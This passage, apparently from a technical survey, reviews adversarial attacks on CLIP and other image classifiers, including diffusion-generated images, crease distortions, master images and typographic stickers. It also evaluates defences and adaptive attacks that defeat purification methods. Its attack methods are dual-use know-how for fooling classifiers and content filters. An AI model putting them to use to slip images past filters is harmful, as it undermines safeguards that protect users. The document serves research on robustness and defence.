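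Collins and colleagues compared several diffusion attacks on ordinary ImageNet classifiers, using ResNet50 as the surrogate. The table shows the percentage of images misclassified, and the second column of results averages this over eight other networks. A higher Inception Score means clearer and more varied images. AdvDiff and NatADiff create images from noise, while the other attacks alter photos.

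| Attack | ResNet50 | Eight other networks | Inception Score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (photos) | 5.3 | 5.7 | 55.0 | 58.0 |
| PGD | 99.4 | 7.3 | – | – |
| DiffAttack | 92.5 | 41.6 | 26.8 | 64.1 |
| ACA | 78.8 | 49.6 | 23.9 | 65.0 |
| AdvDiff | 99.9 | 38.9 | 38.5 | 50.2 |
| NatADiff | 99.3 | 64.3 | 43.2 | 51.4 |

The diffusion attacks transferred far better than PGD. Two of the eight networks had been adversarially trained, and NatADiff still fooled them on about two thirds of images, so training against small perturbations gave them little protection.

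Some of these errors may come from the generated images rather than the classifiers. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to generate images of ImageNet classes without any attack, and a ResNet50 misclassified 60% of them. The rate was still 28% after they dropped ambiguous class names such as "drake". A good part of AdvDiff's 38.9% could therefore come from images that would have been misclassified anyway. A NatADiff prompt such as "banana and burger" may also produce both objects, in which case "banana" is hardly wrong. Neither the Inception Score nor FID would reveal this.

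An attacker can also search for prompts that make an unmodified diffusion model generate images a classifier gets wrong. In *Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2024) varied words for an animal's colour, pose, background and weather, and kept the combinations that most often led a ResNet101 to misclassify the generated images. These prompts caused misclassification in 84.7% of images, compared with 36.5% for random words and 4.1% for plain prompts. Words such as "foggy", "humid" and "stretching" were especially effective.

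This search used CLIP to check that the picture still showed the right animal. *Defensive Adversarial CAPTCHA* (2025) also uses CLIP's gradients to keep generated images true to their subject while it attacks other classifiers. This check can't work in an attack on CLIP itself, because an image that fools CLIP would fail it, so something other than CLIP has to confirm what the picture shows.

### Generated and wrinkled images that fool CLIP

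In *ImageNet-D*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested CLIP's zero-shot classification on images generated with Stable Diffusion, and had people check the labels. They made the images from prompts such as "a backpack in the wheat field", without using gradients to steer them. The images showed 113 kinds of object with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials. They were mostly easy for OpenAI's L/14, which classified 94–96% of them correctly.

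The team then kept only the pictures that fooled all four surrogate models (three CLIP encoders and an ordinary ResNet50). Graduate students removed bad images, and 679 paid workers checked whether the main object was recognizable as the stated class or could serve the same purpose. Their agreement was 91%. The final set has 4,835 images. The table shows accuracy in percent for networks not used in the selection.

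| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet101 | 62.5 | 22.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 64.1 | 21.6 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.0 | 21.9 |
| Ordinary ResNet101 | 67.7 | 12.6 |
| Ordinary ViT-B/16 | 72.1 | 12.0 |

CLIP loses 40 to 46 points of accuracy on pictures that people can still label. The ordinary networks lose more, although most of the surrogates were CLIP models. In the white-box results, by contrast, CLIP fails at smaller budgets than the ordinary networks do. Selection is also slow, because at an error rate of 4–6% an attacker would need to generate roughly 20 pictures for each one that fools L/14, and then discard those that don't show the object.

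Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Surfaces Lie*, attack CLIP by distorting a photo as if it were printed on creased cloth. They describe the creases as a height map h(u, v) over the image. Each point then takes its colour from a nearby position, displaced in proportion to the slope of the map:

(u, v) → ( u + γ₁ · ∂h/∂u, v + γ₂ · ∂h/∂v )

The attack also darkens or brightens the image along the folds. It multiplies colour values by factors as low as 0.4. That would turn a value of 200 into 80, a change 60 times as large as a budget of 2/255 allows. A genetic algorithm tries up to 350 settings per image, using only CLIP's outputs. It first searches for creases that cause a wrong answer, then for ones that keep the image close to the original, as measured by SSIM and LPIPS.

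The table shows zero-shot accuracy in percent on 300 photos from 30 classes, together with three earlier attacks that use light or shadow.

| Attack | OpenCLIP B/16 | MetaCLIP L/14 | EVA-CLIP G/14 | OpenAI L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 98 | 98 | 93 |
| Natural light | 94 | 97 | 97 | 93 |
| Shadow | 84 | 82 | 95 | 79 |
| ITA (lighting) | 46 | 64 | 84 | 51 |
| Wrinkles | 43 | 58 | 66 | 42 |

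The wrinkle attack leaves accuracy far higher than PGD does at 2/255, but it needs no gradients. It clearly beats ITA on EVA-CLIP, but with only 300 photos, its lead on OpenCLIP may be due to chance. GPT-4o rated the naturalness of the altered photos between 2.3 and 2.7, compared with 3.65 for clean photos, although Hu and colleagues call the changes subtle. These ratings don't establish that people would still name the right object.

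The masks and style changes that Zimmerli and colleagues tested are also easy to see, but nobody optimized them against a particular model.

### One image for many prompts

The attacks above make CLIP choose the wrong text for an image. An attacker can also make it choose the wrong image for a text. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, searched for single images that match many prompts better than real photos do. For prompts t₁ to tₙ, they

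maximise the lowest of cos( φ(x), ψ(t₁) ), …, cos( φ(x), ψ(tₙ) )

Raising the lowest cosine similarity instead of the average keeps the image from matching a few prompts very well and the rest badly. The team made such images in three ways. One follows the gradient from a random starting image and produces an unrecognizable one. Another searches the latent codes of Stable Diffusion's decoder without gradients, so it doesn't need CLIP's weights. The third runs PGD on an ordinary photo with a budget of 15/255. This attack worked poorly at 10/255 or less, so matching many prompts takes a much larger change than matching one.

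In a test with ten famous paintings, the real works had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with their own titles. The image from the random start scored about 0.54 with all ten titles, so it would rank first in a search for any of them.

The master images matter mainly for search, where the system ranks images against a fixed prompt. A single upload could appear at the top for many queries. Freiberger and colleagues suggest someone could use this to bury censored topics or to advertise a product under its rivals' names.

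The modality gap probably makes this possible. L/14's prompt embeddings lie close together, so an embedding pointing toward their average would have a cosine similarity of about 0.87 with each. An image therefore only has to move part of the way across the gap to score higher than every real photo.

Freiberger and colleagues tested this by moving all image and text embeddings a quarter of the way toward each other. This halves the gap, and they chose this amount to preserve as much of CLIP's accuracy as possible. The table gives results for L/14 and images that target 25 ImageNet classes. It shows the percentage of real photos from those classes that match their own class name less well than the master image does.

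| How the image was made | Original CLIP | Same image, narrower gap | New image, made for the narrower gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, random start | 99.9 | 3.2 | 63.2 |
| Search without gradients | 97.9 | 1.3 | 38.6 |
| PGD on a photo | 99.8 | 1.9 | 44.6 |

Narrowing the gap makes existing master images almost ineffective, but an attacker who knows about the change can make new ones that still score higher than 39–63% of real photos. This is consistent with the theorems of Chowers and colleagues, because those concern which text is nearest to a given image, and master images change which image is nearest to a given text.

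The images also matched prompts that the team hadn't targeted. On the other 975 ImageNet classes, the images scored higher than 74–89% of real photos on average. SigLIP was also vulnerable to the PGD version of the attack, so replacing CLIP's loss with SigLIP's doesn't remove the problem.

### Written words

CLIP learned from web images that often contain text, and it can recognize written words. Wang and colleagues exploited this ability in a typographic attack in the RoZ benchmark. They picked a random wrong class for each image and wrote its name on the picture, in eight places on ImageNet photos and four on CIFAR-10 images. The table shows accuracy and, in brackets, how often the network predicted the written class, both in percent.

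| Network | ImageNet with text | CIFAR-10 with text |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet50 | 22.6 (40.4) | 0.2 (99.4) |
| Ordinary ResNet50 | 68.7 (0.03) | 13.9 (8.2) |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 45.1 (13.1) | 17.1 (77.5) |
| Ordinary ViT-B/32 | 75.0 (0.02) | 65.1 (3.7) |

Wang and colleagues report that CLIP's accuracy on these sets averaged 34.7 points below that of ordinary classifiers. This compares two kinds of model, not CLIP with and without the text. Adding the text lowered B/32's accuracy on ImageNet by 18 points, from 63.4% to 45.1%. The figures in brackets separate two causes of error. The ordinary ResNet50 does badly on CIFAR-10 because the letters cover much of a tiny picture, but it rarely picks the written class, whereas CLIP's ResNet50 picks it almost every time.

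In *Pixels still beat text* (March 2021), Fort pasted handwritten class names onto CIFAR-10 images. With the correct name on every image, CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%. With a wrong name, CLIP typically switched to the written class. Fort then attacked the labelled images with small pixel changes, which easily changed CLIP's answer to a third class. In one case, CLIP classified a bird labelled "deer" as a deer, and the pixel attack changed its answer to "automobile" with 98% probability.

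When Fort allowed changes only outside the sticker, the attack still worked, and the probability of "automobile" was 96%. With changes only inside it, the attack often failed at the same perturbation budget, perhaps because the sticker covers a small area. These are single examples without success rates, but they suggest that legible text that makes CLIP more accurate doesn't make it harder to attack.

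### When the wrong answer is partly right

Fort argues that a sticker shouldn't count as a traditional adversarial attack, while Wang and colleagues list it as one. It counts under the definition with f(x) and o(x), since a person asked to name the animal would say "dog" regardless of what is written on the sticker. But CLIP was trained to match images with captions, and writing in an image is often good evidence about its caption. When CLIP answers "bird" for a dog labelled "bird", it gets the animal wrong, but it bases the answer on a word that is really in the image. A PGD perturbation of 1/255 gives people no such reason to answer "bird".

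This makes the sticker less puzzling than the perturbation, but no less useful to an attacker. It also suggests that the user could try to make CLIP ignore text, though that would not help against small pixel changes.

When an attack changes the object in an image, a person's answer may change along with CLIP's. *Ensemble everything everywhere* treats this as the ideal outcome of an attack, in which a change that alters the model's classification also alters a person's. If an attack gradually turns a photo of a dog into a cat, "cat" eventually becomes the correct label, and CLIP is no longer wrong to choose it. NatADiff is designed to produce images near that point.

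A fair test would show people the finished image without the intended label and let them choose from the same list of classes as CLIP. An image would count only if most people agreed on a class and CLIP chose another. The check in *ImageNet-D* comes close, but its workers judged whether a stated class fitted the image, so they might accept either object's class for a picture with two objects.

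## How far can the loss of accuracy be prevented, and at what cost?

Some defences against small pixel changes retrain CLIP's image encoder on attacked images. This preserves a good part of its accuracy under attack but usually lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. Other defences leave the weights unchanged and correct each image, or its embedding, before classification. These have some of the highest published accuracies under attack, but those figures often come from tests where the attack did not account for the correction or could not get useful gradients through it.

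### Two objectives for adversarial fine-tuning

Adversarial fine-tuning attacks each batch of training images with PGD, using the image encoder's current weights, and then adjusts those weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. The text encoder's weights don't change. Most versions for CLIP build on one of two losses.

TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training) comes from *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*. It keeps each attacked image z close to the prompt for its true class y. Schlarmann and colleagues write the loss as follows, leaving out the logit scale:

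L_TeCoA = −log( exp(cos(φ(z), ψ(t_y))) / Σₖ exp(cos(φ(z), ψ(tₖ))) )

This is the cross-entropy of the zero-shot classifier. The attack raises it by changing z, and the training lowers it by changing the encoder φ. TeCoA needs labelled images, usually from ImageNet, and uses only the prompts for ImageNet's classes. The loss has no term that preserves the encoder's ability to recognize other classes.

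Schlarmann and colleagues designed FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings) to avoid this. It uses no labels or prompts. It keeps the attacked image's embedding close to the embedding that the original encoder φ₀ gives the clean image x:

L_FARE = max over ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖²

The inner attack uses the label-free objective, which moves an embedding as far as possible. Since z can be the clean image itself, a low loss also means that the new encoder gives the clean image nearly the same embedding as the old one did. The new encoder should then work with any class prompts that worked with the old one.

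### Accuracy after fine-tuning

Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned L/14 with both losses on ImageNet, at budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. They tested the resulting models with two 100-step APGD attacks. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 2/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 | 13 other sets, clean | 13 other sets, 2/255 | 13 other sets, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
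| Original CLIP | 74.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 80.2 | 62.3 | 37.3 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 74.2 | 46.1 | 16.6 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 75.2 | 60.6 | 44.3 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 70.4 | 52.4 | 33.3 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

On the 13 datasets not used in training, the encoders trained against perturbations of up to 2/255 are about 43% accurate under attacks of that size, while the original encoder's accuracy falls to zero. TeCoA lowers clean accuracy by 13 points, and FARE lowers it by 6. TeCoA does much better on ImageNet, but it was trained with ImageNet's labels, so that result is not zero-shot.

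FARE's half-point lead over TeCoA at 4/255 comes from PCAM, the two-class set of microscope images. Both encoders have a clean accuracy of 50% there, the same as guessing. An encoder can be hard to attack without being useful if it gives every image the same answer. Without PCAM, both average about 31%.

The averages also hide large differences between test sets. With TeCoA trained at 2/255, clean accuracy fell only from 99.3% to 96.1% on the everyday objects of STL-10, but from 77.9% to 50.1% on car models and from 62.6% to 26.1% on the satellite images of EuroSAT. FARE's clean accuracy was 70.5% on car models, but no better than TeCoA's on EuroSAT.

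Xing and colleagues found that fine-tuned encoders respond orders of magnitude less to random noise than the original encoder does, which may explain why fine distinctions suffer. An encoder that is less sensitive to small pixel changes is harder to attack, but it may also miss details that separate one car model from another. In their tests, FARE reduced this sensitivity less than TeCoA did, and it kept more clean accuracy but less robust accuracy.

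The training images matter too. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on TinyImageNet, a smaller collection of low-resolution photos, using two-step attacks at 1/255. They tested with ten-step PGD at 1/255 on their 16 test sets, where the original CLIP averages 61.5% accuracy on clean images and 2.7% under attack.

| Method | Clean | 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 40.3% | 26.5% |
| PMG-AFT | 42.3% | 28.8% |
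| FARE | 51.0% | 20.0% |

*Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* introduces PMG-AFT, a method that adds penalties for departing from the original CLIP. TeCoA raised clean accuracy on TinyImageNet from 57.6% to 70.9% but lowered it by 21 points on the other datasets, a clear sign that it overfit to TinyImageNet.

Newer methods change how they make the attacked images or what they compare them with. For example, Zhang, Huang and colleagues attack several descriptions of each class, and Fu and colleagues train one CLIP model with another's outputs. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* also aims to keep the model's confidence in line with its accuracy under attack.

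### Adversarial training on web data

If fine-tuning fails partly because ImageNet is too narrow, training on attacked images from across the web should do better. *Double Visual Defense* trained an H/14 encoder, ΔCLIP, this way, using CLIP's contrastive loss on images that PGD had altered to match the wrong captions.

Attacking every image is expensive, so most of the training used small images and few attack steps:

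| Stage | Image width | Images seen | Attack steps | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 pixels | 5.12 billion | 2 | 4/255 |
| 2 | 224 pixels | 512 million | 3 | 4/255 |
| 3 | 336 pixels | 128 million | 4 | 8/255 |

The images came from DataComp-1B, a public web collection. Half of the captions were the original web text and half were synthetic. The team trained the text encoder on clean data beforehand and froze it.

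The next table compares accuracy in percent under the same two APGD attacks at 4/255. The last two columns show averages over nine other test sets that aren't variants of ImageNet.

| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 4/255 | Nine other sets, clean | Nine other sets, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI L/14, 336 pixels | 76.6 | 0.0 | 72.7 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA L/14, trained at 4/255 | 74.9 | 42.5 | 47.8 | 23.3 |
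| FARE L/14, trained at 4/255 | 70.8 | 35.4 | 56.6 | 23.8 |
| ΔCLIP H/14, 336 pixels | 74.8 | 60.0 | 73.0 | 56.3 |

ΔCLIP more than doubles the robust accuracy of the fine-tuned encoders on the nine datasets and matches OpenAI's encoder on clean images. When identifying car models, it correctly classifies 91.7% of clean images and 88.0% of attacked ones, so an encoder can resist small perturbations and still tell similar objects apart.

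It does less well on some datasets. On EuroSAT, its accuracy is 37.8% on clean images and 5.0% under attack. On ImageNet-A, a set of photos that ordinary classifiers tend to get wrong, it scores 46.1% without an attack, compared with 77.5% for OpenAI's encoder. Its score is still about twice that of either encoder fine-tuned at 4/255.

The comparison also makes the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training look smaller than it is. ΔCLIP has more than twice as many parameters as the L/14 models, and it was trained on different images and better captions. An H/14 trained on the same data without attacks would probably be more accurate on clean images than ΔCLIP. The paper doesn't include one, so it doesn't show how much adversarial training reduced clean accuracy, or how much of the gain in robustness came from the larger model.

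### Counterattacks and false stability

Xing and colleagues leave the encoder unchanged and defend CLIP when it receives an image. Their method relies on the fact that random noise n of up to 4/255 moves the embeddings of attacked images unusually little, which they call false stability. They measure the movement relative to the embedding's length:

τ = ‖φ(x + n) − φ(x)‖ / ‖φ(x)‖

With stronger noise, τ rises sharply for attacked images, while for clean images it grows steadily.

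They explain false stability by arguing that PGD moves an image to a point where the encoder responds strongly in a few directions, which random noise mostly misses. The measurement is more convincing than this explanation, because a stronger response in some directions wouldn't make the embedding move less unless the response in the others also weakened.

The defence, test-time counterattacks (TTC), adds such noise to each incoming image and classifies the noisy image if τ is at least 0.2. If τ is lower, the defender runs a few steps of the label-free attack, with a budget of 4/255, to move the embedding away from its starting point. This assumes that moving an attacked embedding away from its position will improve the classification, even without information about the right class. TTC combines the perturbations from all the steps, giving later ones more weight.

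On the 16 test sets, two counterattack steps gave 59.8% clean accuracy and 39.2% accuracy under PGD at 1/255. At 4/255, five steps gave 56.0% clean accuracy and 20.6% under PGD. Random noise alone left accuracy under the 1/255 attack at 3.9%, so the counterattack accounts for most of the improvement.

The average loss on clean images is small, but on ImageNet clean accuracy fell from 59.7% to 49.4% with two steps and to 34.0% with five. The defender doesn't know in advance how strong an attack will be, and using enough steps to counter a strong one lowers accuracy on clean images.

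TTC can also run on a fine-tuned encoder. It raised FARE's accuracy at 1/255 from 20.0% to 33.9%, but TeCoA's only from 26.5% to 29.1%. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) builds on TTC by guiding the counterattack with several views of the image.

### Blurring the image and purifying the embedding

*Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (CSR) gives the correction a direction. Attacks on CLIP mostly use fine detail, so a blurred copy of an attacked image loses much of the perturbation. The method works as follows:

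1. Blur the image and compare the embeddings of the two versions.
2. If their cosine is at least 0.85, classify the original image.
3. Otherwise, take three PGD steps within a budget of 4/255 that move the embedding toward that of the blurred image and away from its starting point.
4. Classify the version that did best on this objective.

CSR doesn't classify the blurred copy because blurring also removes details that CLIP needs. In the paper's tests with B/16, simply blurring every image gave 56.7% clean accuracy and 34.5% at 1/255.

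An attacked image's embedding can be stable under random noise but unstable under blurring, because noise leaves most of the attacker's pattern in place, whereas blurring removes part of it. Attacked images can therefore be unstable in the first step's check despite their false stability under noise.

*CLIPure* corrects the image embedding instead of the pixels. Its faster version, CLIPure-Cos, moves the embedding in small steps toward that of a blank prompt, "a photo of a." with no class name. The idea is that clean images match this prompt better than attacked ones do. CLIPure-Diff instead uses a diffusion model of CLIP's embeddings to estimate how natural an embedding is.

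The published results come from tests with different encoders, images and attacks, so they can't be used to rank the methods in the table. Accuracy is in percent. The figure for CSR at 4/255 is an average of its results on four groups of test sets, weighted by the number of sets in each group.

| Defence | Test images | Attack | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC, 2 steps | 16 sets | PGD, 1/255 | 59.8 | 39.2 |
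| TTC, 5 steps | 16 sets | PGD, 4/255 | 56.0 | 20.6 |
| CSR, B/16 | 16 sets | PGD, 1/255 | 62.9 | 58.1 |
| CSR, B/16 | 16 sets | AutoAttack, 4/255 | 62.9 | 52.4 |
| CLIPure-Diff | ImageNet | AutoAttack, 4/255 | 73.1 | 65.0 |
| CLIPure-Cos | ImageNet | AutoAttack, 4/255 | 76.3 | 72.6 |

CLIPure-Cos appears to beat ΔCLIP by more than 12 points on ImageNet without training. CSR's accuracy depends heavily on the encoder. Against perturbations of 1/255, it averages 58.1% with B/16 and about 65% with L/14, but only 41% with B/32.

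### Attacking the whole defence

An adaptive attack treats the correction as part of the model. If P is the correction and f the classifier, the attacker should

maximise L( f(P(x + δ)), y ) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

A fine-tuned encoder has no separate correction, so an ordinary white-box attack already does this. That makes the figures for TeCoA, FARE and ΔCLIP easier to trust than those in the last table, although a stronger attack could still lower them.

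When P involves random noise, a perturbation based on the gradient for one draw of the noise may not work for the next. Attackers usually address this by averaging the gradient over many draws, which is called expectation over transformation (EOT). If part of P has no useful gradient, the attacker can replace that part with a smooth approximation when calculating gradients. This is called BPDA.

CLIPure shows how an evaluation can fail even when the attack appears to include the defence. Each step of its correction uses a gradient, so the attacker needs second derivatives to calculate how that gradient changes with the image. By default, the software library PyTorch treats the correction's gradient as a constant, so the attack still runs but follows the wrong gradient.

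Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, restored the missing part of the gradient and repeated AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Accuracy under attack fell from the published 91.1% to 0.0% for CLIPure-Cos, and from 88.0% to 0.0% for CLIPure-Diff. *CLIPure* also reports tests with BPDA and EOT, but EOT's averaging over noise doesn't restore a gradient that the program has cut off. Wesego and Rooshenas, who propose a purification method of their own, don't conclude that all corrections of this kind must fail.

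The update rule of CLIPure-Cos suggests that it had little chance of working. Let u be the direction of the image embedding and b that of the blank prompt. Moving u toward b always gives a mixture αu + βb, however many steps it takes. Apart from a common factor, the score of a class with prompt embedding tₖ is then

α u·tₖ + β b·tₖ

As long as α stays positive, purification only raises the scores of prompts that resemble the blank one. If "dog" and "cat" resemble it equally, purification can't change which of them scores higher. Otherwise it shifts the boundary between them, and the attacker has to move the embedding slightly more or slightly less. This is a small obstacle, given how much a perturbation of 1/255 can change the cosine similarities.

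*MANI-Pure* (2025) got a very different result from its own test of CLIPure with a ResNet101 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 69.0% on clean images, 64.3% under AutoAttack and 59.2% under BPDA. This result is weaker evidence than a successful attack, which proves that adversarial images exist, because an attack that fails may just be too weak. The tests also used different encoders, but the argument about the blank prompt applies to any encoder.

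The original test of TTC was weaker because Xing and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows CLIP's weights but not that the user runs counterattacks. They acknowledge that adaptive attacks can get around defences of this kind and describe one for TTC that approximates the counterattack with a single step, but they report no results for it.

TTC may fail even against attacks that aren't adapted to it. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* tested it on B/16 with AutoAttack at 4/255, and accuracy was at most 0.6% in each of the four groups of test sets. Even with PGD at 1/255 on B/32, the encoder that Xing and colleagues probably used, TTC averaged about 31%, compared with the 39% originally reported.

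An attacker who knows about TTC could also try to get past its check by altering the image so that its τ is above 0.2. TTC then adds only random noise, which does almost nothing against an attack.

**CSR** has higher figures, but they seem to come from attacks on plain CLIP, with the defence added afterwards. With CSR, B/16 classified 22.7% of clean aircraft photos correctly and 31.2% of attacked ones. On Country211, a set of photos from 211 countries, the figures were 16.6% and 22.9%. An attacker who takes the defence into account could simply leave the image unchanged, so accuracy should never be higher on attacked images than on clean ones. Testing on different samples of images could explain small gains, but probably not these.

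In the same paper, the average accuracy of FARE, a fine-tuned encoder, fell only from 50.1% to 48.9% under ten steps of PGD at 1/255. When Xing and colleagues attacked their own FARE encoder directly, with the same budget and number of steps, accuracy fell from 51.0% to 20.0%. The two encoders were trained differently, but a drop of about 1 point instead of 31 is also what one would expect if the images in the first test had been made to fool a different model.

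Attacks on plain CLIP could even help CSR find the right answer. An untargeted attack uses the true label to push the embedding away from the true class, so a correction that reverses the push moves the embedding back toward that class, even on photos that CLIP would have misclassified without the attack. This fits the results on ImageNet at 4/255, where CSR scored 60.1% against the untargeted attack but 45.0% against a targeted attack and 47.6% against a label-free one, neither of which uses the true label. An untargeted attack is normally the easiest to carry out against an undefended classifier with many classes.

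An adaptive attack on CSR would have to pass the blur check or still work after the correction. The check allows some movement between the two embeddings, because embeddings of length one with a cosine of 0.85 are 0.55 apart, while the dog photo is only 0.06 from the boundary with "cat". Blurring also moves the embeddings of clean photos, which takes up part of the allowed distance. The attacker could add a penalty to the loss to keep the cosine above 0.85, and run the attack through all three correction steps in case the penalty fails.

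### Stronger attacks on simpler corrections

Some older defences fail even when the attacker makes no special effort to defeat them. Test-time transformation ensembling (TTE) classifies several crops and mirror images of a photo and combines the answers. In tests by Xing and colleagues, it kept CLIP's full accuracy on clean images and scored 33.3% against perturbations of size 1/255, but only 7.8% at 4/255. Its accuracy at 1/255 varied by about 4 points between runs, so a single run isn't a reliable measure.

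*ReACT-CLIP* (2026) likewise found that accuracy with TTE fell below 10% at a perturbation budget of 4/255 and close to zero at 16/255. With Hedge Defense, which changes the image to raise the loss for all classes, accuracy reached zero at 8/255. The paper concludes that corrections of a fixed strength don't work against attacks much stronger than those they were set up for. It proposes a defence that doesn't require knowledge of the budget, and reports higher accuracy than with either of the other methods at every budget from 1/255 upward. That advantage may not hold against attackers who include the defence in their gradient calculations.

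*Backdoor as Probe*, from September 2026, lists several other methods that adjust the prompts for each image. R-TPT, another such defence, averaged 51.2% accuracy at 1/255 in the CSR tests. Its accuracy fell to about 30% under AutoAttack at 4/255, even though those attacks probably didn't target R-TPT either.

### Training time, running time and clean accuracy

Fine-tuning takes much less compute than training CLIP. Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned on two passes through ImageNet, with ten attack steps per image, and they estimate that this took about 0.2% of the compute of the original training. Fine-tuning doesn't change how long the encoder takes to classify an image.

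Training ΔCLIP took about a week on a large cluster of Google's TPU v4 chips. Counting the attack steps and adjusting for image size, this was equivalent to roughly 7 billion passes at 224 pixels. OpenAI's CLIP needed 12.8 billion, but its encoder was much smaller, so the two probably took similar amounts of computation. ΔCLIP took several hundred times as much computation as FARE. But if the group that trains such a model releases the weights, others don't have to repeat the training.

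Corrections need no training, but they make every image take longer to classify. The table gives running times as multiples of plain CLIP's, as measured in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* and *CLIPure*.

| Defence | Time per image |
|---|---|
| TeCoA or FARE | 1 |
| CLIPure-Cos | 1.1 |
| CSR, clean image | 1.2 |
| TTE | 1.6 |
| CSR, attacked image | 7.8 |
| TTC | 10 |
| CLIPure-Diff | 28 |
| R-TPT | 52 |

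CSR is fast on clean images because most of them pass the blur check. Someone who sends it many attacked images can therefore slow it down, even if the correction works.

For fine-tuned encoders, the main cost is lower accuracy on ordinary photos, and whether it is worth paying depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose a share p of images carries an attack at 2/255 and the rest are clean. On the 13 test sets, the original L/14 gets 73.1% of the clean images right and none of the attacked ones. FARE, trained at 2/255, gets 67.0% and 43.1%. FARE is more accurate overall when

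67.0 (1 − p) + 43.1 p > 73.1 (1 − p)

which means when p is above about 12%. For TeCoA the threshold is 23%. Few photo collections contain that many attacked images, so someone who only wants the most correct labels should usually keep the original encoder. A content filter is different, because an attacker may need only one image to get through, and that mistake can matter far more than a few extra errors on harmless photos.
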